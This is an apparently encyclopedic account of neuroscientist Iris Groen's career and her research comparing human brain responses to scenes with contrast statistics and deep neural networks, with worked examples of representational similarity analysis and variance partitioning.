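# Iris Groen: career and research on scene perception, the brain and neural networks

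## Groen's career, collaborators and methods

Iris Groen is a Dutch computational neuroscientist and an associate professor at the Informatics Institute of the University of Amsterdam. She studies how the human brain makes sense of real-world scenes and, more recently, of videos. She works with explicit models of what the visual system might compute, from formulas with a handful of parameters to large artificial neural networks, and compares their output with recordings from human brains. People grasp a photograph of a street or a beach in a fraction of a second. In that time they could be extracting the pattern of edges, the objects, the layout of the space or the things one could do there. In much of her research, Groen tries to tell these possibilities apart, which is difficult because they occur together in real photographs. A beach, for example, has water, sand, a wide horizon and somewhere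 to swim.

### From psychology to computer science

Groen took all her degrees in Amsterdam. The University of Amsterdam lists a bachelor's degree in psychobiology (2006), a master's in brain and cognitive sciences (2009) and a doctorate in psychology (2014). According to the university's register of doctorates, she received her doctorate on 4 September 2014 cum laude, a distinction Dutch universities give to few dissertations. In her thesis, *Scene Statistics*, she examined how much of rapid scene perception could rest on simple measurements of contrast. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist who works on vision and consciousness, supervised the thesis with co-supervisors Steven Scholte and Sennay Ghebreab. Ghebreab is now a professor of socially intelligent AI at the institute where Groen works.

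Groen then held two postdoctoral posts in the United States, first in Chris Baker's group at the National Institute of Mental Health, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then in Jonathan Winawer's at New York University. With Baker she studied scene-selective cortex, the brain regions that respond more to scenes than to single objects or faces, and with Winawer she studied the timing of visual responses. The bibliographic entry *Iris I. A. Groen* lists her at NIH from 2014 to 2017 and at New York University from 2017 to 2020. Neurotree's *Iris Groen*, part of a family tree of neuroscientists that its users fill in, gives the same starting years. Neither is an official record, but the years fit the firm dates before and after these posts.

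The University of Amsterdam announced that Groen would join its Informatics Institute in September 2020 as an assistant professor. A psychologist by training, she joined the Video & Image Sense Lab, a computer-vision group, and kept an affiliation with the Department of Brain and Cognition, where she had done her doctorate.

She came back with a MacGillavry Fellowship, which the university's Faculty of Science uses to recruit women scientists, and a VENI, a grant from the Dutch research council, NWO, for researchers who recently completed a PhD. Her VENI project used deep neural networks as models to study how the brain recognizes which actions are possible in a scene. In October 2025 she won a VIDI, the next grant in the series, which is meant to let researchers build their own group. The project, BrainShorts, is about how the brain understands short videos. The University of Amsterdam's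 *Vidi grants for 25 UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2025) lists funding of up to €850,000 per VIDI project, so Groen may have received less. NWO funded 149 of 778 proposals (19%) in that round, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Vidi grants awarded to 149 talented scientists*.

Groen is an associate professor. Her own contact page gives this title, as does a University of Amsterdam news item about a school visit on 29 May 2026, *IvI professors bring brain science and algorithms to Amsterdam primary schools* (2026). The institute's lab page still lists her as an assistant professor. The university does not seem to have published the date of her promotion. It probably came between the end of October 2025 and May 2026, because a copy of her social media profile from no earlier than the end of October still gives the lower rank, although people do not always update such profiles promptly.

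Groen chaired the eighth Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, held at the University of Amsterdam from 12 to 15 August 2025. It is the main annual meeting for researchers who build computational models of the mind and brain. She had prepared it for a year with Scholte and others, and Groen (2025) put attendance at nearly 1,000. Keynote speakers from across the field included Nancy Kanwisher, best known for identifying a face-selective region of the human brain, and Ellie Pavlick, who works on language models and spoke about how neural systems combine concepts.

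### Collaborators and students

Scholte is Groen's most constant collaborator. Besides the thesis and the conference, the two have organised an eight-day summer school on "Neuro-AI", the use of AI and neuroscience to inform each other, and they supervise students together. Cees Snoek, a computer-vision researcher in the Video & Image Sense Lab, is the other regular co-supervisor. Most of Groen's doctoral students have therefore had a second supervisor who either studies brains, as she does, or builds neural networks, and the students' own backgrounds are similarly mixed.

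On the group's *Team* page, four doctoral students describe their research. Amber Brands, who started in October 2020 with degrees in psychobiology and brain science, studies how visual responses change over time and what mechanisms could produce the changes. Clemens Bartnik, whom Groen supervises with Snoek, looks for representations of navigational affordances, the ways a person can move through a place, in the visual system and in computer models. Christina Sartzetaki, an electrical engineer funded by the European AI network ELLIS, compares video networks with human brains and behaviour, also under Groen and Snoek. She hopes that networks that match people more closely will be more robust and generalise better. The page is undated and some of these projects began years ago, so some of the four may no longer be students.

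Niklas Müller came from computer science and AI, and works with Groen and Scholte on inductive biases, the assumptions a designer builds into a network before it has seen any data. At the 2025 conference, Müller presented related work on receptive fields. A receptive field is the patch of the visual field to which a neuron or group of neurons responds. Researchers usually assume that a group's receptive field is Gaussian, shaped like a smooth round hill. Müller dropped this assumption and estimated the shape from a network's internal maps of the image. According to Groen, this predicted the recordings better and revealed some surprising shapes.

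Some of Groen's other collaborations have appeared at AI conferences. *BrainACTIV*, which Diego Garcia Cerdas, Sartzetaki, Groen and three others presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses an image generator to alter a photograph so that a chosen brain region should respond to it more or less strongly. The differences between the original and altered pictures suggest what the region responds to. Groen has acknowledged that the team predicted responses to the altered images with separate models and had not yet shown the images to people in a scanner. Until someone does, the method's findings about the brain are only as reliable as the models.

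### Recording the brain and modelling it

Groen uses three main methods to record brain activity, each with weaknesses that another makes up for. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks this activity to the millisecond, but the skull and scalp blur the signal, making its source in the brain hard to locate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. It can localise a response to within a few millimetres, but the blood supply reacts slowly. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event, long after a viewer has understood the picture.

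Electrocorticography (ECoG) largely avoids this trade-off because the electrodes lie directly on the surface of the brain. Placing them requires surgery that a vision experiment alone would not justify, so the volunteers are patients, mostly people with severe epilepsy whose doctors need to find out where the seizures start. Few patients are available, and doctors place the electrodes according to medical need, so they may not cover the areas a vision scientist wants to study. The Dutch science magazine *KIJK* ran an article on Groen's ECoG work in October 2025, according to the University of Amsterdam's *2025 in the media* (2025).

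A recording of brain activity shows when and where something happens, but researchers need a model to work out what the brain is computing. Since the 2010s the most successful models of visual cortex have been deep neural networks (DNNs). A DNN consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over millions of examples so that the last layer gives better answers, such as the right label for a photograph. Afterwards a researcher can show the network any picture and read off the activity of every unit, which no one can do with a human brain.

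DNNs predict activity in visual cortex better than any earlier kind of model, as Groen points out, even though engineers mostly did not design them to resemble the brain. This explains why a neuroscientist might want to work in an informatics institute. But a network with millions of weights can predict a brain response well without anyone knowing which of its features made the prediction accurate.

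One way to relate a neural network to the brain is with an encoding model. The researcher fits a formula that predicts the response at one brain location from the network's activity, then tests it on images not used in the fitting. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares how images relate to one another in the network and in the brain, so it needs no formula linking network units to brain locations.

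### Representational similarity in numbers

In a hypothetical example, fMRI measures responses at three spots in visual cortex to photographs of a lake, a beach and a street. The responses are (1, 2, 3) for the lake, (1, 3, 2) for the beach and (3, 2, 1) for the street. Researchers commonly measure how different two patterns are as 1 minus their correlation. This dissimilarity is 0 when the patterns rise and fall together perfectly and 2 when they are exact opposites. It is 0.5 for lake and beach (correlation 0.5), 1.5 for beach and street (correlation −0.5) and 2 for lake and street (correlation −1).

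Now show the same photographs to two networks and do the same sum with the activity of their units. It does not matter that a network has thousands of units and the brain recording only three spots, since both end up as one number per pair of images. Let the results be these:

| Pair of images | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and beach | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Beach and street | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
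| Lake and street | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The last step is to compare the columns, often by rank order alone. Network A ranks the pairs from most to least alike in the same order as the brain, so the rank correlation is 1. Network B represents the beach and the street almost identically, perhaps because both photographs are mostly grey and brown, and represents the lake differently from both. Its rank correlation with the brain is −0.5. On this evidence, network A's representation of the scenes is closer to the brain's.

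Three pairs are far too little evidence, because they can be ranked in only six orders, so a network with no relation to the brain would score a perfect 1 one time in six. But the number of pairs grows quickly, since *n* images give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for a hundred images. The same technique also links EEG and fMRI. Researchers can compute a table of dissimilarities for every few milliseconds after the picture appears with EEG, and for every brain region with fMRI, to test when and where a given model fits.

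A good fit does not show why the model fits. In the example, network A might group the lake with the beach because both contain water, because both have an open horizon or because one can swim in both. Since such properties often occur together, Groen usually measures unique variance, the part of a measured pattern that one model explains and the competing models do not. Suppose a model based on objects explains 22% of the variation in the brain's dissimilarities, and adding a model based on possible actions raises this to 30%. The unique variance of the action model is then 8%. The action model might have explained 20% by itself, but 12 points of that are shared with the object model, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether objects or actions account for them.

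The 8% is "unique" only relative to the alternatives in the comparison. If the experimenter left out an alternative, such as colour, that alternative may account for part of the 8%.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers treat a high RSA score as a sign of representational alignment, meaning that two systems, such as a brain and a DNN, represent the same inputs in similar ways. Groen co-authored a long survey on the subject, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, with Ilia Sucholutsky, Lukas Muttenthaler and a large group from neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning. ML Anthology's *Groen, Iris* lists it under the 2025 volume of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The survey starts from the premise that these fields had been studying much the same thing under different names, and it offers them a common vocabulary. It treats alignment as a matter of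 degree between any two information-processing systems, including people and networks. It also distinguishes measuring alignment from increasing it, for example by training a network to judge the similarity of images as people do. Sartzetaki's doctoral project aims both to measure alignment and to increase it.

"Alignment" usually has a different meaning in AI safety, where it refers to getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. A system can be aligned in one sense without being aligned in the other. An RSA score describes how a system sorts a set of inputs but does not describe what the system then does with them. The same vision network could closely match human visual cortex whether it steered an ambulance or a weapon. A chess program may represent positions in a way no human does and still do exactly what its owner wants. Human-like representations may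 make a network's mistakes rarer or easier to foresee, but that is a hypothesis to test and does not follow from the definition. The rest of this account uses "alignment" in the representational sense.

### Public comments on AI and the brain

Groen often explains research in the Dutch media, and for some years her usual subject was brain decoding, the reconstruction of what a person saw or heard from recordings of brain activity. Her *Media & Outreach* page lists comments to *Science News* and *Scientific American* on a 2023 study that used an AI image generator to reconstruct pictures from fMRI, and to the newspaper *de Volkskrant* on brain implants. In late 2024 she made a video on "brain reading" for the trade publication Emerce. According to the University of Amsterdam's *2024 in the media* (2024), the video covered methods used inside and outside the skull and the risks, including the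 consequences of AI errors. No public statement by Groen on the risks of AI in general, or on its regulation, was found.

In 2025 journalists began to ask Groen about chatbots. On 27 June, on the radio programme *Met het oog op morgen*, she discussed *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. According to Open Access Government's *Learning with AI* (2026), three groups of students wrote short essays over four months using ChatGPT, Google Search or no technology, while the researchers recorded EEG. Brain activity was highest in the group without technology, which also wrote the best essays, and lowest in the ChatGPT group.

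The programme's summary was that using ChatGPT impairs our thinking. Groen was more careful in a post three days later, calling the study still very "preliminary" but saying she thought it important to pay attention to how AI affects learning and thinking. Her caution seems right, because lower activity while a chatbot does part of the writing is roughly what one would expect, and it need not mean that the writer has lost any ability. Showing such a loss would require testing people again without the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues did so in a final session, but with only 18 people. Groen returned to the subject that December in the university magazine *Folia*, in an article on whether students are losing their critical thinking skills.

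The following winter she discussed AI and the brain, and her plans for the VIDI project, on Dutch national television. The only record of this appearance is a post by Groen linking to the public broadcaster's streaming service. Groen doesn't name the programme in the post, but its position among her other posts suggests that the broadcast was between mid-November 2025 and mid-February 2026. In February 2026 she also joined a podcast about the Pixar film *WALL-E* and people's relationship with technology. The podcast is the only item under her name in the University of Amsterdam's *In the media* (2026) up to the end of September.

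## Doctoral work on contrast statistics and rapid scene perception

In her thesis, *Scene statistics* (2014), Groen started from the fact that physical laws make the visible world regular. A forest, for instance, reliably produces a different mix of edges from a beach. Her main hypothesis was that the brain uses these statistical regularities to categorise scenes rapidly, perhaps without first identifying any object. She tested computational models of the regularities in ten experiments by comparing them with people's judgements and with EEG and fMRI recordings.

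The models grew out of earlier work by her supervisors. In *Brain responses strongly correlate with Weibull image statistics when processing natural images* (2009), Scholte, Ghebreab and colleagues recorded EEG while people looked at 1,599 photographs. Two numbers describing the contrast in each photograph explained up to 71% of the variance in the early response, after averaging over participants. Groen investigated what these two numbers mean for perception.

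### From a photograph to two numbers

Contrast here means a local difference in brightness. It is high at the outline of a dark tree against the sky and close to zero within the sky. In *Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity* (2012), Groen, Ghebreab and colleagues measured it with filters that imitate neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. They used filters of five sizes, each twice as large as the one before, because edges in a scene can be fine or coarse. They then passed the output through a function that levels off at high contrast, as the responses of LGN neurons do.

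At each location in the image, the program keeps the response of only one filter, the smallest whose output exceeds the noise expected for that filter. Small filters locate an edge precisely but easily mistake noise for an edge, while large filters are more reliable but blur the detail. The result is one contrast value per pixel. The program sorts these values into a histogram with 256 bins, which records how often each strength of contrast occurs and discards where it occurs. Finally, it fits a curve called a Weibull function to the histogram:

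*p*(*r*) = *c* · exp[−((*r* − μ)/β)^γ]

Here *r* is the strength of contrast and *p*(*r*) is how often it occurs. The constant *c* makes the frequencies add up to 1. The origin μ is usually close to zero in photographs, and the researchers remove it to cancel out differences in lighting. That leaves beta (β) and gamma (γ) to describe the image. *Low-level contrast statistics are diagnostic of invariance of natural textures* (Groen, Ghebreab and colleagues, 2012) omits the minus sign from the formula, but this must be a misprint, because without it the curve would rise forever. Textbook formulas for the Weibull distribution usually have an extra factor in front.

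Beta sets the width of the curve, so doubling every contrast in an image doubles beta. Gamma sets the shape. When gamma is 1, a contrast of three times beta occurs about 5% as often as a contrast of zero. When gamma is 2, it occurs only about 0.01% as often, and the curve is half of a Gaussian curve. A low gamma therefore describes an image with many near-zero contrasts and a long tail of rare, strong ones.

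A leaf lying on snow is such an image. Most of the picture is blank, and the few contrasts along the leaf's outline are strong. Gamma is low, and so is beta, because the outline, though sharp, takes up so little of the picture. A field of grass has edges of many strengths everywhere, so the histogram approaches a Gaussian and gamma approaches 2. Beta then depends on how strongly the blades stand out from one another. At one point in their discussion, Groen and colleagues link a high beta with weaker edges, but the formula and their results support the opposite reading.

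Groen usually calls the beta-like measure "contrast energy" and the gamma-like measure "spatial coherence". The second name is confusing because a high value means the scene is cluttered and fragmented, and so less coherent.

It is hard to see how the brain could fit a Weibull function, but neurons can easily add up their inputs. Scholte and colleagues therefore simulated two types of visual cell, X-cells and Y-cells, and summed their outputs over each image. The X-cell total correlated 0.95 with beta. The Y-cell total correlated 0.70 with gamma, and combining the two types raised this to 0.82. Groen and colleagues used filters of several sizes and found higher correlations in a set of texture photographs, 0.99 for beta and 0.95 for gamma. These results make it plausible that visual cortex could obtain both values from its ordinary input, but they do not show that it does.

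The Weibull function describes most photographs well. Scholte and colleagues found that 60% of 45,000 stock photos had strictly Weibull-shaped histograms, and most of the rest came close or were highly regular. In *Statistics of deep generated images*, Zeng, Lu and Borji (2017) also found the shape in cartoons and in the output of three early image generators, whose pictures people could easily tell from real ones. Because the shape is so common, any use to the brain would have to come from how beta and gamma differ between scenes.

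### The dead-leaves experiments

Groen and colleagues studied those differences using "dead leaves", artificial images of overlapping disks, like leaves on a forest floor. These images share some of the low-level structure of real scenes but show nothing a person could name, so meaning would not be a distraction. The disks were opaque or transparent, looked flat or rounded, and varied in size and in how the sizes were distributed. Combinations of these properties made 16 categories of 16 images each.

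Nineteen people saw each image twice, for 100 milliseconds each time, while the researchers recorded EEG. Their task was to tell the dead leaves from scrambled photographs, so they had no reason to think about the 16 categories. In a separate task without EEG, twelve other people saw two images side by side for 50 milliseconds and judged whether both belonged to the same category.

The researchers compared the Weibull parameters with two alternative descriptions of each image. Fourier statistics measure how contrast is divided between coarse and fine detail. Skewness and kurtosis describe how lopsided the contrast histogram is and how heavy its tails are. The first row of the table gives the best fit at the electrode over the middle of the back of the head. The r² value is the share of the variance in the response that the statistics explain.

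| Measure | Weibull | Fourier | Skewness and kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best EEG fit, range over participants (r²) | 0.12 to 0.80 | 0.08 to 0.59 | 0.02 to 0.23 |
| Highest unique variance in EEG | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Highest correlation with EEG dissimilarities (RSA) | 0.67 | 0.22 | not significant |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier using the statistics | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| Correlation with the categories people confused | 0.46 | 0.07 | −0.20 |

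Averaged over participants, the Weibull fit peaked early, 113 milliseconds after the image appeared. Beta made its largest unique contribution at 109 milliseconds and gamma at 164. The wide range between participants seems to come largely from recording quality, since people with clearer EEG signals also had better fits. The unique variance is small because the three descriptions overlap. Still, the Weibull parameters gave the best fit in every participant at the 113-millisecond peak, after a correction for each model's number of parameters.

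People judged 93% of the pairs correctly, but someone who always answered "different" would have scored about 94%, because 15 of every 16 pairs came from different categories. The mistakes are more informative, since people mostly confused transparent categories with one another, and these categories also had similar Weibull values and evoked similar EEG responses.

Fourier statistics separated the 16 categories almost perfectly but did not predict which ones people confused. An image can contain information that a computer easily extracts but the brain does not use. However, a classifier that is right 99% of the time makes too few errors to compare well with people's. The EEG comparison avoids this problem because it uses the distances between all pairs of images, and the Weibull parameters did much better there too. Still, the Weibull parameters' correlation of 0.46 with people's confusions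 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

The companion study used photographs of real materials such as wool, sand and bread, each taken under five lights and at four rotations. Groen and colleagues chose ten materials whose contrast statistics changed a lot with lighting and rotation, and ten whose statistics stayed nearly constant. People more often judged two photographs of the same material to be different when its statistics varied. In a separate EEG experiment, the angle of the light drove most of the differences between responses to the variable materials, while the differences for the constant materials depended entirely on which material was shown. Some materials look the same under different lights partly because their contrast hardly changes, so the brain may have less correcting to do than one would think.

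### Naturalness and attention

Groen and her colleagues moved on to real scenes in *From image statistics to scene gist* (2013). "Gist" is the global first impression of a scene, and the study examined one part of it, whether a place looks natural or man-made. The researchers recorded EEG while participants rated a large set of scenes for naturalness, and analyzed the response to each scene instead of averaging over categories.

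Contrast energy and spatial coherence both affected the EEG response between 100 and 150 milliseconds after the scene appeared. The effect of contrast energy then faded, while that of spatial coherence lasted up to 250 milliseconds. Spatial coherence also had more influence on the ratings, and only spatial coherence was related to the brain activity that distinguished scenes rated natural from scenes rated man-made. These differences suggest that the EEG reflected more than the amount of contrast reaching the eye.

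In *The time course of natural scene perception with reduced attention*, Groen, Ghebreab, Lamme and Scholte (2016) ran two EEG experiments to test whether brain responses to a scene depend on people trying to judge it. Participants either sorted scenes as man-made or natural, or did a task on unrelated stimuli that appeared in the centre or the periphery of the scenes. For about the first 250 milliseconds after a scene appeared, attention made no difference to the responses, which still distinguished man-made from natural scenes and varied with the contrast statistics of individual scenes.

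Attention did matter later on. When people attended to the scenes, the difference between man-made and natural scenes lasted longer, the responses became more sensitive to the statistics, and people remembered the scenes better. The early result is consistent with a fast, largely automatic measurement. But people doing a task in the middle of a photograph can still give some attention to the rest of it, so the experiments do not show that the measurement needs no attention.

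### Feedback in cluttered scenes

At the end of the thesis, Groen suggested that the brain might also use these statistics to estimate how coherent a scene is, and so adjust how it processes everything else, such as objects. An animal on an empty plain is easy to separate from its background, whereas one in undergrowth may need more processing. Some of this extra processing could be feedback, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones after the first sweep of activity.

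Groen, Sara Jahfari and colleagues (2018) tested the suggestion in *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection in natural scenes*. Participants had to detect animals in photographs of low, medium and high complexity, selected using contrast energy and spatial coherence. fMRI showed that the presence of an animal increased activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, only in highly complex scenes. EEG showed that animals in those scenes evoked a stronger response from about 220 milliseconds, late enough for feedback.

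The case for feedback needs both EEG, which shows that an effect came late, and fMRI, which shows that one occurred in V1. Behaviour also supported feedback, since people did worse on complex scenes when they had to answer quickly. A fitted drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, showed that evidence built up more slowly for complex scenes. From trial to trial, the rate of build-up was linked to the size of the late EEG response.

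### Replication and the question of cause

*Low-Level Contrast Statistics of Natural Images Can Modulate the Frequency*, by researchers at Monash University and Tehran University of Medical Sciences, repeated the basic EEG comparison. Thirteen men looked at 1,000 photographs, half of which showed animals, for about 70 milliseconds each. Beta and gamma again predicted the responses better than Fourier statistics did, and two ordinary measures of overall contrast did not predict them significantly. But the effects were far smaller than in Amsterdam. The best r² for any participant was 0.18 for beta, 0.15 for gamma and 0.075 for a Fourier statistic, and the average for beta was 0.075.

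The researchers thought the main reason was that they had used single responses, while the Amsterdam group had usually averaged two to four responses to each image, which removes noise. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Groen and colleagues also analysed their dead-leaves data without it and still reached an r² of 0.71. The choice of images probably matters more. The categories of dead-leaves images differ strongly in contrast and in little else, whereas photographs of animals, streets and mountains differ in many other ways that affect the brain. The ranking of the statistics therefore seems solid, but the 80% figure should not be taken as typical of everyday vision.

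Groen also co-authored experiments on the scene properties that contrast statistics are supposed to signal. In *Artificially-generated Scenes Demonstrate the Importance of Global Scene Properties for Scene Perception*, Mzozoyana, Lowe and colleagues (2017) studied the P2, a peak in the EEG about 220 milliseconds after a scene appears. Earlier work with photographs had shown that the height of the P2 depends on whether a scene is natural or man-made and open or closed, and that it also varies with the computed statistics of single images. In the artificial scenes, naturalness and openness had the same effects on the P2 and also affected two earlier peaks. These properties therefore affect the brain's response across very different kinds of pictures. Contrast statistics may still explain part of the effect, since open and closed scenes tend to differ in clutter whether they are photographed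 or artificial.

All these EEG results are correlations, and some correlation is expected because neurons in early visual cortex respond to contrast. Their combined activity should vary with contrast statistics even if no later stage of the brain used them. The link between spatial coherence and naturalness ratings is stronger evidence that the brain uses these statistics, but natural and man-made scenes also differ in their objects, colours and straight lines. A viewer could judge naturalness from any of these and the correlation would still appear.

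A better test is to change the statistics of a scene while keeping its category the same. Other groups had done this with several low-level properties, and Groen and colleagues acknowledged that the results were mixed. In some experiments, the changes affected early brain responses and how accurately people categorised images. In others, early brain activity still distinguished the categories after researchers had equalised the low-level properties. Low-level statistics can therefore contribute to rapid categorisation but are unlikely to be its only basis.

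Noor Seijdel, a co-author of the 2018 study, and colleagues tested the feedback hypothesis more directly in *Recurrent processing during object recognition* (2021). They showed 60 people objects on backgrounds of increasing complexity. On some trials the picture was followed by a mask, a meaningless pattern that vision scientists think disrupts feedback while leaving the first sweep of activity mostly intact. The mask impaired recognition more as the backgrounds became more complex. Seijdel also wrote a thesis, *Object recognition put in context*, on whether the brain adjusts its processing to the complexity of a scene.

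Because the experimenters controlled both the background and the mask, this is evidence that late processing helps people recognise objects in clutter. It does not establish how the brain determines that a scene needs such processing. The brain might first measure something like spatial coherence and then use more feedback if needed, as Groen proposed. Alternatively, feedback might continue until the object is clear, which would take longer in a cluttered scene even if the brain did not measure clutter.

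## What the brain represents in a scene: objects, functions and possible movements

At the NIH, Groen took up the problem that the properties of real scenes are correlated, which also limits her doctoral results. An fMRI experiment by another group had compared spatial frequency (how fine or coarse the detail is), apparent distance and the meaning of the scene. All three explained the same variance in the brain's responses, so any of them could have been the cause.

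In 2017, Groen, Edward Silson and Baker reviewed the roles of low-level and high-level scene properties. Much of the debate concerns three scene-selective regions: the parahippocampal place area on the underside of the brain, the occipital place area on the outer surface towards the back, and the medial place area on the inner surface between the hemispheres.

Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, tried to take the bundles apart. They compared three models of what makes two scenes alike:

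- **Functions:** the actions that online workers said people could carry out in each kind of scene.
- **Objects:** the things that online workers said each scene contained.
- **DNN features:** activity in a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, mostly of objects.

From about five million online judgements, Michelle Greene and others had already found that these three models best predicted how people categorise scenes. But the models overlap across ordinary photographs, so a computer program searched for a set of 30 scene categories that would keep them as distinct as possible. It drew 10,000 random sets, recorded the lowest correlations between the models, and then kept drawing until it found a set with even lower correlations. In the final set, the correlations between the models' dissimilarities were 0.23 to 0.26, so any two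 models shared about 6% of their variance.

Twenty people looked at photographs from these categories in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than most hospital scanners. Each photograph appeared for half a second while the participants judged which arm of a small central cross was longer, a task unrelated to the scenes. On another day, they arranged the same 120 photographs on a screen by dragging similar scenes close together, deciding for themselves what "similar" meant. The distances on the screen gave a table of dissimilarities to compare with those measured in the brain.

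### Dividing up the explained variance

Variance partitioning gives each model's unique variance and also the parts that models share. With three models it takes seven regressions: one with all three, one with each pair and one with each model by itself. Subtracting their R² values gives the unique variance of functions:

unique(functions) = R²(functions, DNN, objects) − R²(DNN, objects)

Similar subtractions give the overlaps. For example, the part that functions and DNN features share with each other but not with objects is:

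R²(functions, objects) + R²(DNN, objects) − R²(objects) − R²(functions, DNN, objects)

For the sorting task, the three models together explained 50.3% of the variance in the average arrangement. Of this explained variance, Groen and colleagues attribute 37.6% to functions alone, 29.0% to DNN features alone and 1.4% to objects alone. Functions therefore uniquely account for about 19% of the total variance, and the other two models would have explained about 31% without the function model.

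| Source of explained variance | Sorting: share of total | Sorting: share of explained | Parahippocampal area: share of explained | Occipital area: share of explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 18.9% | 37.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| DNN features only | 14.6% | 29.0% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| Objects only | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Shared by two or three models | 16.1% | 32.0% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

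Functions made the largest unique contribution to how people sorted the scenes but almost none to responses in the two brain areas, where DNN features contributed most. Results for the medial place area were inconclusive because its response patterns did not replicate across two sets of photographs.

In the sorting task, functions matched people's arrangements only slightly better than DNN features did. Individual participants' arrangements had an average correlation of 0.29 with functions and 0.26 with DNN features, a difference that could easily be chance. Functions were the best model for 12 of the 20 participants. The share of explained variance that each model uniquely contributes also depends on the choice of pictures. In Greene's original data, which covered 311 categories, DNN features uniquely contributed 7.1% of the explained variance. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed the same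 data using only their 30 categories, the figure rose to 28.0%.

The brain measurements were noisy, which is another reason for caution about the failure to detect a contribution from functions. Two groups of people sorted different photographs of the same categories, and their results correlated at 0.73. The corresponding correlations for the parahippocampal and occipital areas were only 0.26 and 0.23. That much noise could hide a weak contribution from functions, although the contribution from DNN features was still clear.

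### Looking for the missing functions

One of two explanations Groen and colleagues considered was that the brain represents functions outside the scene-selective regions. They searched the rest of the scanned cortex and found two candidate regions, one on the underside of both hemispheres and one on the outer surface of the left hemisphere. But the categories that stood out most there mostly contained photographs of people doing things, so these regions may have been responding to bodies or movement. Their activity also did not match how people had sorted the scenes.

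The left outer surface of the brain is still a plausible place to look. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, by another group, reports that a region there organizes its responses to body parts and objects by action-related properties, such as whether one can grasp them. The networks in that study had no such organization. However, whether one can grasp an object is a much narrower matter than what people do in a place such as an airport.

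The other possible explanation was the task, since judging the arms of a cross may give viewers little reason to think about what a place is for. To test this, eight people, four of them from the first experiment, silently named each scene in the scanner. Naming the scenes strengthened the match between activity in the parahippocampal and occipital areas and DNN features, but not the match with functions. This is evidence against inattention alone as the explanation, though functions may still matter only when people compare scenes side by side, as they did when sorting them.

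Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, give some support to the idea that the task matters. They related brain responses in 29 people to how quickly other people categorised the same 60 scenes. When people judged whether a scene was natural or man-made, their speed was related to responses in largely different parts of visual cortex than when they judged whether it was, say, a beach. In both tasks, features from the middle layers of neural networks accounted for part of the link.

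Middle layers also fitted brain responses well in the 2018 study. In the parahippocampal area, the third of AlexNet's eight layers fitted about as well as the last two, and in the occipital area, a network trained on scenes fitted best at the third layer. The good fit of "DNN features" may therefore mean that these areas mostly represent visual patterns of intermediate complexity, rather than that they recognise objects or places. Such patterns help with many tasks but are not enough to determine what a place is for.

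### Six ways to move

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordances" for the actions that an environment offers an individual. In 2017, Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein reported that the occipital place area represents where one can walk in indoor scenes, which seemed to conflict with Groen's result. In Amsterdam, Groen returned to the study of possible actions with a narrower focus on locomotive affordances, the ways of moving that a place offers. Her doctoral student Clemens Bartnik led a study of walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing.

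For *Humans and CNNs see differently*, Bartnik and Groen (2023) collected 231 photographs of indoor, natural and man-made outdoor scenes, taken at eye level and without prominent objects, people or animals. They had 152 people label the photographs online, with about 22 judging each property of each photograph. Each scene's profile consisted of the proportions of people who thought each of six actions possible there. Two scenes counted as similar if the same actions scored high and low in both. The profiles varied along three main dimensions, one for swimming and boating, one for cycling and driving, and one for climbing, with walking in the middle.

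The participants also labelled the scenes' objects, materials, category and global properties. These descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another but only 0.30 with the action profiles. *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), a conference report on the same project, states that other visual properties together explained only about 20% of the variance in ratings of which actions, such as swimming, people thought they could do in a scene.

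In the fMRI experiment, 20 people viewed 90 of the photographs while doing three tasks: naming possible movements, naming objects, and a task at the centre of the screen unrelated to the scene. In the first 12 people, the action profiles correlated with all three scene-selective regions more strongly than any other labelled property did. This could have reflected overlap with the other properties, but the full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), found affordance information in scene-selective cortex that objects, materials, scene category and global properties did not explain.

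In the 2024 conference report, the group called the affordance representations task-dependent because the correlations were higher when people named actions or objects than when they did the unrelated task. In the 2025 paper, however, the group called them independent of the task. These descriptions can both be true if affordance information is present in every task but clearer when people attend to the scene. The higher correlations during object naming fit this explanation, since an effect specific to thinking about movement should have appeared mainly in the action task.

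Groen went a little further in the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study, saying that the brain processes possible actions automatically. The result from the unrelated task supports this, but the same people also named the actions in other parts of the experiment, and some may have kept thinking about them, depending on the order of the tasks. Bonner and Epstein had already reported a kind of affordance in the brain, although the announcement presents the study as the first demonstration that affordances are measurable there. The study is new in the range of movements and places it covers.

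### Why the 2018 and 2025 results differ

Bartnik and Groen suggested that the 2018 study conflicts with Bonner and Epstein's because the two studies sampled different actions and environments and defined affordances differently. The same reasons apply to the conflict between the 2018 study and Bartnik and Groen's own.

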